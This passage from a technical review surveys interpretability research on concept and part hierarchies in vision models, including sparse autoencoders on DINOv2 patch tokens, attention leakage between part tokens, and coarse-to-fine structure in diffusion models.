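A vector trained with only the broad label also carries finer distinctions. This isn't too surprising, because the classifier needs them. In the kitchens, it has to name the recipe, and a smoothie and a banana bread can both contain fruit. We can infer little from the scores about the thousands of features that matched nothing. For ImageNet, the researchers started from 55 broad WordNet groups, named the discovered sub-concepts automatically, and asked 20 people about them. In 68% of the answers, people said the sub-concept was an example of its parent or the same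 thing, compared with 4% for randomly chosen words. They agreed that a picture showed the named sub-concept 55% of the time, compared with 1% for random pictures.

### What happens when a person corrects a sub-concept

The main practical benefit is that a person can correct the classifier's concepts and rerun the prediction. If the classifier wrongly detects onions, the person sets that probability to 0. If it misses them, the person sets the probability to 1, which also marks "contains vegetables" as present, replaces the parent's vector with the one for onions, and sets every other sub-concept in that group to 0. Setting the others to 0 works for digits, since a digit can't be both 4 and 6, but not for kitchens, which can contain both onions and carrots.

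Correcting sub-concepts generally raised the accuracy of the final answer, though some corrections had no effect and a few lowered it very slightly. In the version without the new labels, corrections could lower accuracy. For birds and kitchens, corrections helped more than they did in a flat classifier with the same concepts but no links between parents and children. This is evidence that the built-in hierarchy is useful, but not that an ordinary network has one, because training included random corrections to teach the classifier to respond to them. Before any corrections, adding the sub-concepts lowered accuracy only slightly, from 76% to 74% for birds and from 79% to 78% for ImageNet.

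*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) added another level. It replaced the ordinary SAE with one that has 4,096 sub-concept features, each with its own dictionary of 512 finer features that can contribute only when their parent is active. This design resembles H-SAE, whose child features were mostly incoherent. Hill and colleagues again discarded features that matched no withheld concept, so their results don't show whether the typical child feature was more coherent than in H-SAE.

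Only a new set of rendered kitchens had labels for the third level. These labels distinguish five varieties of apple, five of potato and three of pepper, and some recipes depend on the variety. Most varieties had a matching feature in every run. The classifier scored 0.80 on ingredients and 0.79 on varieties. Its overall accuracy was within about a point of the two-level version's on every set of pictures.

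Corrections were less reliable with the extra level. Many still improved the final answer, but others had no effect or lowered accuracy, most noticeably in the new kitchens. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause. A feature that matches "red apple" imperfectly may respond partly to the colour of the worktop or to another red fruit. When a person confirms that the apple is red, the classifier receives the vector for that slightly different concept, so an accurate correction can lead to a wrong recipe. Correcting the original, human-labelled concepts worked as well as it had with two levels.

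## DINOv2 patches: do features correspond to parts of objects?

Most of the trees so far came from whole-image vectors, which are poorly suited to finding parts. A feature of such a vector may respond to pictures that contain a turtle shell, but it has no position, so nobody can tell whether it detects the shell or the turtle around it. Each patch token has a position in the image. DINOv2-B, a mid-sized version of DINOv2, produces 768 numbers for each of the 256 squares in its grid. If one feature is active on the squares with a corgi's head and another on the squares with its legs, a researcher can compare both maps with part outlines that people have drawn.

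A good match between a feature and a part shows where the feature fires but not what it responds to, because attention moves information between patches in every layer. By the last layer, the token for a patch of wing may contain a lot of information about the head.

### Which features classification, segmentation and depth rely on

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2-B's tokens for ImageNet pictures, with about eight features active per token. SAEs often learn different features from one training run to the next. To make the features more stable, the researchers required each one's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The features still account for over 88% of the variance.

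They then examined simple linear readouts for three tasks: naming the object, outlining regions (segmentation) and estimating how far away things are. A linear readout only adds up weighted activations, so the contribution of feature $i$ to output $c$ is easy to calculate:

$$\text{importance} = \bar{z}_i\,(d_i \cdot w_c)$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the feature's average strength, $d_i$ is its direction, and $w_c$ is the readout's weights for that output. A rare feature with an average strength of 0.02 and an alignment of 10 matters as much as a common feature with an average strength of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.5.

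The three tasks rely on largely different features. Classification uses a wide range of features from the dictionary, including ones for objects and their parts. The 50 most important features for segmentation all fire along outlines, whether of an animal's ear or a tower. To study the depth features, the researchers altered the pictures, for example by blurring away shadows, and grouped the features by which changes affected them. One group responds to converging lines of perspective, another to soft shadows, and a third to abrupt changes between fine and coarse texture. Much of what DINOv2 computes for a square is therefore unrelated to object parts.

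Classification also uses an odd type of feature that the researchers call "Elsewhere". For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features fires on much of the picture but not on the animal. It stops firing when the researchers remove the animal, so it isn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues interpret it as a form of negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not in this square. A plainer explanation is that attention copies evidence for "rabbit" to the surrounding squares, and the dictionary has separate features for this evidence on and off the animal. Under either explanation, the heat map is misleading because it highlights the grass even though the rabbit caused the activation.

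### A token as a sum of points from several regions

SAEs are based on the idea that a token is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, but this dictionary doesn't quite fit that idea. The 100 most important features for a task point in more similar directions than randomly chosen features do. Some pairs of features, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, point in almost exactly opposite directions. The tokens of a single picture also form a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers remove the components that encode position. The researchers therefore propose that a token is a sum of points, each from a different convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

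A triangle drawn on paper, with corners labeled "rabbit", "fox" and "cat", can illustrate this. Each point inside is a mixture of the three that adds up to 100%, such as 80% rabbit, 15% fox and 5% cat. A pencil standing upright on the paper runs from "brown" at the bottom to "white" at the top. A token is the sum of one point in the triangle and one height on the pencil, and all the possible sums fill a triangular prism. A real token might also add points from other regions, for depth or position in the picture.

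In a sparse sum of directions, a concept's strength has no upper limit. "Rabbit" can have strength 5 or 50, and raising it need not change "fox". In the prism, a token can be at most 100% "rabbit", and moving it towards "rabbit" moves it away from "fox", "cat" or both. Someone steering the network towards "rabbit" would therefore move the token to that corner and no further, because the network never computes tokens beyond it.

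The theoretical argument for the proposal is based on how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from the picture's tokens, so its output lies in a convex region with some of those vectors as corners. A layer then adds up the outputs of its heads, which matches the proposal. But the corners change with every picture, so the argument doesn't show that there are fixed landmarks such as "rabbit". It also covers only the output of one attention layer, while a token includes what earlier layers contributed.

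The evidence that DINOv2's tokens lie in a sum of convex regions is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. Straight lines between two tokens quickly leave the area where real tokens lie, while paths that hop between similar tokens stay close to it. But a straight line between two points in a sum of convex regions should never leave it, because the sum is itself convex. The result fits the proposal only if different tokens draw on different sets of regions, which the proposal allows, or if real tokens fill only part of the shape. In another test, ten landmarks per picture reconstructed the tokens with less error than a sparse autoencoder did. However, fitting landmarks to each picture is easier than finding one dictionary for all pictures, and the test used a single region rather than a sum of several.

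If the proposal is right, activations from one layer aren't enough to determine which regions produced them. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also of three line segments. Someone who saw only the hexagon couldn't tell whether the network had two concepts with three landmarks each or three concepts with two each. The researchers suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to settle such cases.

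### Why a feature's map has holes in it

A feature often fires on only part of the thing it represents, though it should fire on all of it whether concepts are arrows or regions. For example, a grass feature fires on some image patches of a lawn, while different features fire on the rest. Absorption can cause such gaps, but Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point to another cause in the loss that SAEs minimise.

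That loss adds up the error and the sparsity penalty one square at a time. Shuffling a picture's 256 tokens would not change the total, so training does not favour one feature that covers the lawn over two that cover scattered halves of it. In effect, the SAE treats neighbouring squares as independent, although they are not. Mencattini and colleagues found that a square's true neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of random squares from the same picture. Nearby squares also stayed more alike than distant ones from the first layer to the last.

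Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, splits the feature strengths at square $i$ into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble the smooth part next door, and a local part $r_i$, which should differ from its neighbours. It adds this penalty to the usual loss:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i \sim j}\big(\|s_i - s_j\|^2 - \|r_i - r_j\|^2\big) + \kappa\sum_i \|r_i\|^2\Big]$$

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring squares, $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\kappa$ is just large enough to keep the total from going below zero. For a row of five squares, $\kappa$ is 3.62. The table gives the bracketed value when every active feature has strength 1.

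| Pattern over five squares | In the smooth part | In the local part |
|---|---|---|
| One grass feature on all five | 0 | 18.1 |
| Two grass features on alternate squares | 8 | 10.1 |
| A flower on the middle square | 2 | 1.6 |

An ordinary SAE's sparsity penalty is the same for the first two patterns, since the strengths add up to 5 in both. The new penalty is lowest when one smooth feature describes the lawn and a local feature describes the flower. The encoder predicts the smooth part of a square using only its neighbours, then represents what remains with local features.

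The researchers tested this on artificial 16×16 grids with known concepts, using 300 settings for each of four types of SAE. The spatial version recovered the true concepts better in every setting for two types, in 98.7% for a third and in 85.7% for the fourth. It probably had some advantage because the researchers gave the data smooth areas and small spots, although they didn't generate it from the exact model that Spatial-SAE assumes. A more informative comparison is with the same two-part code without the spatial penalty. Adding the penalty raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 6.9 percentage points.

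The tests on real pictures used DINOv2-B and ADE20K, a set of scenes with outlined objects and regions. Each category's score was its best feature's performance as a percentage of a trained linear classifier's. With TopK SAEs, the spatial version raised this score from 57.5% to 65.4%. It also raised a measure of how well the features follow region boundaries from 15.5 to 25.9, though some of that gain is expected because the spatial version penalises differences between neighbouring patches. A language model that rated the maps without being told their origin also gave the spatial version higher ratings for all four SAE types.

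This method reconstructs fine detail less well than the ordinary SAE, whose explained variance was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the picture and by 0.37 for those that change from square to square. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts mostly lie in the slow patterns. That is reasonable for grass, ceilings and staircases, which are among their examples, but a bird's bill may cover only one or two squares, so the method could lose parts that small.

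### Three definitions of a part

Three other methods from 2026 also look for structure in patch tokens, and each implies a different definition of a part.

In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, a part is a patch feature that helps to predict a whole-image feature. The method trains one SAE on patch tokens and another on whole-image vectors, then learns a table of weights $C$ that links them:

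$$z_{\text{whole}} \approx \text{ReLU}(C\,\bar{z}_{\text{patch}} + b)$$

Here $\bar{z}_{\text{patch}}$ pools each patch feature's activations over the image. The weights can't be negative, and training drives most of them to zero, so each whole-image feature is linked to only a few patch features.

The researchers tested the links on CLIP with PartImageNet, which adds outlines of 40 types of part to ImageNet pictures from 11 broad categories. They found the best-matching whole-image feature for each category and the best-matching patch feature for each part, then checked which pairs had a link. With their better SAE, the links had an F1 score of 0.893. Links based on how often two features fire together, the rule that Wittenmayer and colleagues used for their trees, scored 0.714.

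This is the group's most direct check of part-of links, but it has two gaps. PartImageNet labels only parts, so a link from "lawn" to "bird" wouldn't count as an error. The final stage of training also adjusts the patch features to better predict the whole-image features. The method recovered 67.5% of the true links before that stage and 88.9% after it, so some of the structure comes from the training rather than CLIP.

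The researchers also suppressed individual part features inside the outlined part. Suppressing the feature for a snake's body lowered the probability of the predicted category by up to 16.7 percentage points on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. Suppression affects the prediction through the learned links and a new classifier, not through CLIP's own layers, so the result shows how the added model uses the feature.

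In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues represent a concept as a small block of directions, and the concept's parts can be regions within that block. To study DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, they used the same method that had joined InceptionV1's curve detectors into one manifold. One block fires on rabbits' ears and another on their faces, and within the face block the nose and the eyes occupy different regions. Blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they could use 16. This account of concepts resembles the proposal about convex regions, since both treat a token as a sum of points, each with a position within its concept. The block features detected ImageNet categories better than single directions did, and their maps were smoother. But the evidence that the nose and eyes are regions of a face block consists of example pictures, not a comparison with part labels.

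*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) defines a part as a region that doesn't overlap any other. It compares DINOv2's patch features with a bank of 1,024 learned prototypes, picks at most 16 for each image, and assigns each patch to exactly one of them. A short code for each region records how it differs from its prototype, for example which type of wheel it shows. A decoder is trained to reproduce DINOv2's whole-image vector from the prototypes, their positions and the codes. Training uses no part labels, category labels or text.

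The decoded vectors gave 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 83.4% for DINOv2's original vectors, so they lose little useful information. Pardyl and colleagues then compared the regions with PartImageNet's outlines, and did the same for three SAEs trained on the same kind of tokens. In the retrieval test, they took one outlined part and ranked the parts in all other pictures by how similar their mix of concepts was to that part's.

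| | TopK SAE | PatchSAE | Matryoshka SAE | DisParQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 2,048 | 49,152 | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Overlap with part outlines (IoU) | 24.8% | 25.0% | 20.5% | 35.9% |
| Locality: concept keeps to one part | 20.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 36.4% |
| Consistency: same part in every picture | 9.8% | 4.4% | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| Top retrieval result shows the same part | 58.3% | 48.6% | 41.2% | 79.7% |

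DisParQ does better than the other methods on every row, but an overlap of 36% is far from a clean division into parts. The comparison limited every method to 16 concepts per picture, but only DisParQ and the TopK SAE were trained with that limit. The other two had it imposed after training. In a separate study, 120 people saw a concept and chose which of four regions in a new picture matched it. They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ, compared with 53% for the concepts of Wittenmayer and colleagues and 25% expected from guessing.

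We can't use these scores to rank DisParQ against the local-global SAE, because the two studies give different locality scores for the same concept model, by Wittenmayer and colleagues. The local-global study uses the published score of 44.3%, whereas Pardyl and colleagues measured 22.9%. DisParQ also can't represent a hierarchy of parts. A square on a corgi's nose belongs to the nose, the head and the dog, but DisParQ can assign it to only one of them.

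### Slots for objects and slots for their parts

Object-centric models make the part-whole relation explicit. They use a fixed number of vectors, called slots, which compete for the squares of a picture and must together reconstruct the squares' original tokens. Ideally, each slot captures one object. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) adds a second level in two ways, using tokens from a small DINOv2. The top-down model finds seven objects and then divides each into four parts. The bottom-up model finds 32 parts and groups them into seven objects.

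On PACO, a dataset with labelled objects and parts, the top-down model found 2.2% of the parts and the bottom-up model found 1.7%. A part counted as found if the model's mask overlapped the labelled outline with an IoU of at least 0.5. When a model found both a part and its object, it nearly always connected them correctly (96.2% accuracy for top-down, 97.7% for bottom-up), but these cases made up less than 1% of all labelled parts. In the top-down model, the correct connection is almost automatic because the part slots are restricted to the area inside their own object.

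The extra level helped a little with other tasks. A language model that received the top-down model's part slots answered 48.6% of questions about pictures correctly, compared with 47.5% with seven ordinary slots, 48.1% with 35 ordinary slots, and 49.3% with DINOv2's patch tokens and no slots. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest that reconstruction alone doesn't determine which division is right. A chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or a collection of surfaces, and any of these divisions may reconstruct the tokens well.

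### Wing tokens that contain information about the head

All these comparisons with part labels test where a feature fires. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) object that an explanation can be wrong even when the location is correct. Suppose a classifier uses the tokens on a bird's wing to identify it as a cardinal, and the heat map highlights the wing. If those tokens also encode the colour of the bill and the shape of the crest, the answer may have depended on the crest. The map correctly shows which tokens the classifier used, but not which part of the bird determined its answer. The researchers call this visual metonymy, after the figure of speech in which something stands for a thing associated with it.

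To test for part specificity, researchers trained linear classifiers to predict labelled attributes, such as bill shape or whether a person is smiling, from the vector for one part at a time. Part specificity is the average precision from the correct part minus the average precision from the other parts. For example, if head tokens predict the head's attributes with an average precision of 0.50 and the rest of the bird predicts them with 0.47, the specificity is 0.03.

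A low value may mean that information has leaked between tokens, but it could also arise because a red head often comes with red wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed each part's vector in two ways. In late masking, they run the whole picture through the network and then average the tokens inside the part. In early masking, they block attention between the parts in every layer, so nothing from the head can reach the wing. Leakage affects only late masking, while a natural correlation between head and wing colour affects both versions.

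| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |

The result is clearest for faces. Wearing a hat is only weakly correlated with smiling, so isolated parts are quite specific, but in DINOv2 over nine tenths of that specificity disappears when the network processes the whole face. For birds, specificity is low even without leakage, which suggests that correlated plumage accounts for much of the overlap. Leakage may not be the only cause of the difference in specificity between the two conditions, because late masking averages patch tokens while early masking gives each part its own copy of the class token.

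In chest X-rays, the researchers checked how often the region that best predicted a disease overlapped with the area radiologists had marked. For RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays, the two overlapped 53% of the time with late masking and 62% with early masking. A doctor who trusted the heat map could believe that a prediction was based on diseased tissue when it was based on something else, such as a drain tube.

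Leakage doesn't affect every feature equally. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of the same picture, one square apart, and compared where each SAE feature of CLIP fired on the squares that both crops shared. These squares had identical pixels in both crops, so a purely local feature should have stayed in place. The largest group of features hardly moved, while smaller groups jumped to other squares. If a feature jumps, its map is poor evidence of what the highlighted square contains. Staying in place is weaker evidence that a feature is local, because a shift of one square leaves almost all of the animal in view. For example, a wing feature could depend on the head and still stay on the wing.

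Aniraj and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage finds the parts from ordinary tokens, and the second processes each part's squares separately. During training, the model predicts from strictly separated parts but uses soft boundaries to calculate how the parts should change. Specificity rose from 0.035 to 0.056 for birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 for faces. On X-rays, the best-predicting region overlapped with the radiologists' marks 76% of the time, compared with 58% for the first stage alone. The discovered parts also matched the labels better, because the model can't use information from outside a part and so has to outline all of it.

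The second stage roughly doubles the computation and produces a different model, so it doesn't explain what an existing DINOv2 classifier used. It also blocks the attention between distant squares that DINOv2 needs to solve visual anagrams. A part token that contains nothing about the rest of the animal is easier to interpret, but it can't show how the part fits into the whole.

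## Diffusion models: when the category and the details of an image are fixed

A diffusion model removes noise from the whole image at once, so a dog's head, its body and the lawn around it take shape together. Researchers can still ask when each property is settled, such as when the image is certain to be of a dog and when the ears get their final shape.

In training, the model learns to reverse a fixed procedure for adding noise. After $t$ steps, a clean picture $x_0$ has become

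$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0 by the last step, $T$. The network estimates the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced $x_t$, and generation moves towards that estimate in small steps.

### A leopard that comes back as a wolf

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photographs for $t$ of a diffusion model's 1,000 steps, then had the model remove it. The model, which generates 256×256-pixel images, takes no category or prompt, so all its information about the original came from the noisy image.

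With little noise, a leopard stayed a leopard but had slightly different eyes. With more noise, the category changed, but some features of the original remained. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears in one case, and a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots in another. A dog became a jaguar that kept the dog's paws and ears.

To measure this, the researchers regenerated 10,000 photographs, ten from each category, at many noise levels. They ran each original and its new version through ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, and compared the activations layer by layer. The similarity of the category scores dropped sharply around $t = T/2$, while the similarity in the early layers declined gradually, and the curves crossed at the transition. Beyond it, the original and new images were most alike in the early layers and least alike in the category scores. Three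 other convolutional classifiers showed the same pattern.

Even after the category is lost, early-layer activations for the original and new images are more alike than those for two unrelated photographs. This suggests that the model builds the new object partly from elements of the old one. The activations support this only for features that early layers detect, such as colours and edges. The evidence that the model reuses paws and ears consists of example pictures.

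The sharp change of category isn't by itself evidence of a hierarchy. When Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on artificial data with two clusters and no parts, the category again changed at a characteristic noise level, but the curves for the different layers fell together and didn't cross.

### A grammar for wholes and parts

The proposed explanation uses the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar that *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced to study how much data deep networks need. A class symbol expands into a group of $s$ symbols, each of these expands into $s$ more, and so on for $L$ levels. Every symbol has $m$ equally likely expansions, called synonyms, and no two symbols share an expansion.

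Here is a small version with invented rules, two levels, and two expansions per symbol. Capital letters could stand for parts such as heads and bodies, and lowercase letters for visible details.

| Symbol | Expansions |
|---|---|
| dog | A B, or C D |
| cat | A D, or B C |
| A | p q, or r s |
| B | p r, or s q |
| C | q p, or s r |
| D | q s, or r p |

Starting from "dog", we might choose A B, then expand A into p q and B into s q. The finished "picture" is p q s q. Each class has eight such pictures, so the rules allow only 16 of the 256 possible strings of four letters. This redundancy makes it possible to repair damage. Suppose noise hides some letters, and a perfect denoiser picks at random from the pictures that fit the rest:

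| After the noise | Pictures that fit | Class |
|---|---|---|
| p q s ? | p q s q | dog |
| ? ? s q | p q s q, r s s q | dog |
| p q ? ? | p q p r, p q s q, p q q s, p q r p | dog or cat, equally likely |

In the first row, the missing letter could be q or r based on its neighbour alone, but it must be q, because s r would make the second part C and no class has A followed by C. In the second row, a detail may change while the class stays the same. In the third, half of the possible results are cats, and each is a new whole that begins with an old part, the dog's p q, like the jaguar with the dog's paws.

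With many levels, the loss of the class becomes abrupt. Let $p$ be the probability that the denoiser assigns to the correct symbol at one level, and $p'$ the same for the level above. If each level has $v$ symbols, the rules allow a share $f = m/v^{s-1}$ of all possible groups. Leaving out a small term, Sclocchi and colleagues derive

$$p' \approx \frac{p^s}{p^s + f(1 - p^s)}.$$

The chance that all $s$ symbols in a group are right is $p^s$. Wrong groups compete with the right one, but $f$ reduces their weight because the rules exclude most of them. For $s = 2$, $m = 8$ and $v = 32$, the values used in the simulations, $f$ is 0.25 and the approximate formula has a threshold at $p = 1/3$. If $p$ starts at 0.5, it climbs to 0.57, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.84 over the next four levels. If it starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09. A slight increase in noise around the threshold therefore hardly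 affects the visible symbols but determines whether the class at the top survives.

The model predicts a transition only if $sf$ is below 1. If the rules allow 60% of all pairs, even a starting value of 0.9 falls to 0.88 at the next level and keeps falling, so with enough levels the slightest noise destroys the class. When $sf$ is below 1, the model also predicts the crossing seen in ConvNeXt. Sclocchi and colleagues confirmed this by calculating the best possible denoising for a ten-level grammar, and with a convolutional network trained to classify strings from a seven-level grammar.

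Photographs have no known list of rules, so the grammar can't predict that their transition should come at $T/2$. The grammar also describes data and an ideal denoiser. None of these measurements was made inside the diffusion model, so they don't show that the model has a feature for paws.

### Coarse-to-fine order without any concepts

The strongest objection is that noise alone produces much of this order. Photographs have far more contrast in their broad patterns than in their fine ones. Suppose a pattern that repeats twice across the picture has 100 times the power of one that repeats 20 times. The noise has equal power at both scales, so it can hide the fine pattern while the broad one remains visible. Any good denoiser will recover the broad layout first and add detail later, whether or not it has learned categories such as dogs. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on this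 line of research, cites earlier studies that describe image denoising as a coarse-to-fine process.

This could also explain some of what survives in the regenerated photographs. The butterfly's colours and the rough outline of the jaguar's paws may be blurry patterns that the noise never erased. ConvNeXt's early layers respond to patches of colour as well as fine edges, so their activations would stay similar. An earlier forward-backward experiment on faces led to the conclusion that only large-scale features survive heavy noise, which Sclocchi and colleagues dispute.

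A follow-up by Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, tried to separate the two explanations. In the grammar, replacing one high-level symbol changes a whole block of visible symbols together, and these blocks should be largest at the transition. To look for such blocks in photographs, the researchers divided each picture into 7×7 patches and measured how far each patch's CLIP vector moved when a diffusion model regenerated the picture. If $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between the changes in patches $i$ and $j$ over repeated runs, the typical block size is

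$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}.$$

$\chi$ is 1 if all 49 patches change independently and 7 if they change in blocks of seven. Using 344 photographs with 128 runs each, the researchers found that $\chi$ peaked at 0.6 to 0.7 of $T$, where the category also changed. This is later than in the first study, but step numbers depend on how quickly a model adds noise, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. As a control, the researchers used random fields in which nearby points are correlated but there is no hierarchy. In these fields, the distance over which points change together kept growing until the last step instead of peaking earlier.

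This is good evidence against an explanation based only on coarse and fine patterns. It is weaker evidence for a hierarchy of parts, because the random fields contain no categories. Many categories without any parts could also make the patches appear to change together, if a change of category altered every patch. At low noise the category would never change, and at very high noise it would almost always change, so in both cases the runs would be much alike. At intermediate noise, some runs would keep the category and others would lose it, and all the patches would share this variation. The shared variation is proportional to $q(1 - q)$, where $q$ is the share of runs that lose the category, and it peaks at $q = 0.5$.

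Neither control combines categories with broad and fine patterns, since the artificial clusters lack the patterns and the random fields lack the categories. Data with both but no parts might reproduce the sharp change of category, the surviving colours and the peak. CLIP's patch tokens are another complication because they also contain information from elsewhere in the picture, so a new category could change many of them at once even where the pixels barely differ.

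Sclocchi and colleagues call the two accounts complementary, one describing pixels and the other meaning. That seems reasonable, and it fits evidence from SAE features that layout appears very early in generation. But it also means we can infer little about learned concepts from finding layout before detail. The reuse of recognisable small parts would be more informative, but so far the evidence for it is a handful of pictures.

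### Learning to combine attributes and parts

Diffusion models also learn some things before others during training, and researchers can study this order by controlling what the model sees. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small diffusion models to draw a shape (circle or triangle) in a given color (red or blue) and size (large or small). The training pictures showed large red circles and the three kinds of shape that differ from them in one attribute: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers then asked the models to draw the four combinations missing from the training pictures.

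The models learned combinations closer to the training data first. By about the 20th pass through the data, they could draw shapes that differed from a training example in one attribute. The small blue triangle, which differs in two, appeared suddenly around the 40th pass. Part of this suddenness comes from the scoring, which multiplies the probabilities that the shape, colour and size are right. If shape and size are already at 0.99 while colour rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the product jumps from 0.10 to 0.88, whereas the average rises only from 0.69 to 0.96. Okawa and colleagues argue that the product is the right measure because a combination requires every attribute to be right.

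How well the model combined attributes also depended on which examples it had seen. When the only small shapes in training were triangles, the model drew small triangles even when asked for small circles, and further training on the missing combinations didn't fix this. In photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes, the order of learning was broadly similar, with an exception.

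These attributes have no levels, since red is not a part of a circle. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) adds levels by using the random hierarchy model. A diffusion model can discover synonyms from the symbols that occur around them. In the small grammar above, p q and r s occur before exactly the same pairs, so the model can treat them alike and look for patterns among the larger units. Favero and colleagues found that the number of examples needed to follow the rules at level $\ell$ grows as $m^{\ell+1}$. With eight synonyms per symbol ($m = 8$), each further level takes eight times as many examples, and a model trained on too few produces strings that are correct locally but make no sense as a whole.

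Deep networks need exponentially more examples as levels are added, but still far fewer than shallow networks. For classifiers, Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes, while shallow networks needed a substantial fraction of all possible strings. With eight classes, three levels, eight symbols per level and eight synonyms per symbol, each a pair of symbols, a deep network needs about 4,100 of the 16.8 million possible strings.

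Favero and colleagues then trained a diffusion model on 64×64-pixel ImageNet pictures. It first produced textures, then vague regions of colour. After 10,000 training steps, or roughly one pass through the data, it drew object-like shapes and parts that didn't fit together, and only later coherent scenes. The researchers also compared a classifier's activations for generated and real pictures. The activations matched in the early layers first and in deeper layers later.

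So the model learns local structure before global structure during training, although it settles the layout before the details when it generates an image. The training order also differs from progressive differentiation, in which a network learns broad distinctions first, but that theory concerns kinds rather than parts. The ImageNet result is consistent with the grammar but doesn't test it closely, because almost any theory would predict that a network learns simple textures before complex scenes. Nobody can count the synonyms in photographs to check the formula, either.

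Shared parts may also explain why a model can draw some combinations it has never seen. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice. A model can learn how a beak and rice go together from pictures of chickens eating rice, and can learn about the peacock's tail from other pictures. In the paper's theory, a model can produce a new combination if its training covered every such lower-level interaction, even if no single picture contained them all. Like the earlier *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues), the paper treats denoising steps as levels of the hierarchy. A training method based on this idea improved results on benchmarks for combining concepts. However, the method also encourages each concept to affect only a small part of the picture, so the improvement doesn't show that steps correspond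 to levels.

### Peaks that merge into a tree of kinds

The grammar is a tree of parts. In September 2026, Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan proposed in *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* that the noise levels of a diffusion model contain a tree of categories. They compared the model with Cobweb, a 1987 program that models how people form concepts. Cobweb sorts examples one at a time into a tree, where each node stores an average example and the variation around it.

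Without noise, each training picture is a separate peak in the probability distribution. Adding noise widens the peaks, and with enough noise they merge. Two equal peaks merge when the standard deviation of the noise reaches half the distance between them. For example, if two corgi photos are at positions 0 and 1 on a line and two cat photos are at 10 and 12, the corgis merge at a standard deviation of 0.5, the cats at 1, and the two groups at about 5. From high noise to low, these mergers form a tree that first separates corgis from cats and then separates the individual photos.

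Wang and colleagues find a peak in a trained diffusion model by adding noise to a picture and repeatedly moving it in the direction in which the model's estimated probability rises fastest. They state that the number of peaks can only fall as the noise grows. This is guaranteed in one dimension, but in higher dimensions adding noise can occasionally create a new peak, so the merging peaks may not form a perfect tree.

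One level of this tree is supposed to match the "basic level" of human concepts. People usually call a corgi a dog rather than a corgi or a mammal, because "dog" is both informative and easy to distinguish from other categories. Wang and colleagues score a concept $c$ by how much more probable its members $x$ become once we know that they belong to it:

$$D(c) = \text{average over members of } \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

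Suppose a new corgi photo has probability 0.01 overall, 0.03 under "mammal", 0.08 under "dog" and 0.02 under a concept based on a single earlier photo. The photo adds 1.1, 2.1 and 0.7 to the three concepts' scores. "Mammal" is too vague, and the concept based on one photo is so narrow that a new corgi barely fits it.

The tests used only MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of the ten handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains similar pictures of ten types of clothing. On both, the score peaked at the third level of Cobweb's tree and near step 150 of the diffusion process. Wang and colleagues then paired each Cobweb concept with the most similar diffusion peaks and compared the mix of digits or clothes in each pair. On a scale where 0 means identical, the mixes differed by 0.45 on MNIST and 0.42 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for shuffled pairs.

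The two methods clearly group these pictures in similar ways, but shuffling is a lenient comparison because any two methods that put similar-looking digits together would beat it. The groups also match human categories less closely than the term "basic level" implies. At its best level, the diffusion model had 150 peaks for MNIST's ten digits, or about 15 per digit, and Cobweb had 93 concepts. These peaks and concepts look more like different ways of writing a digit than like the ten digit categories.

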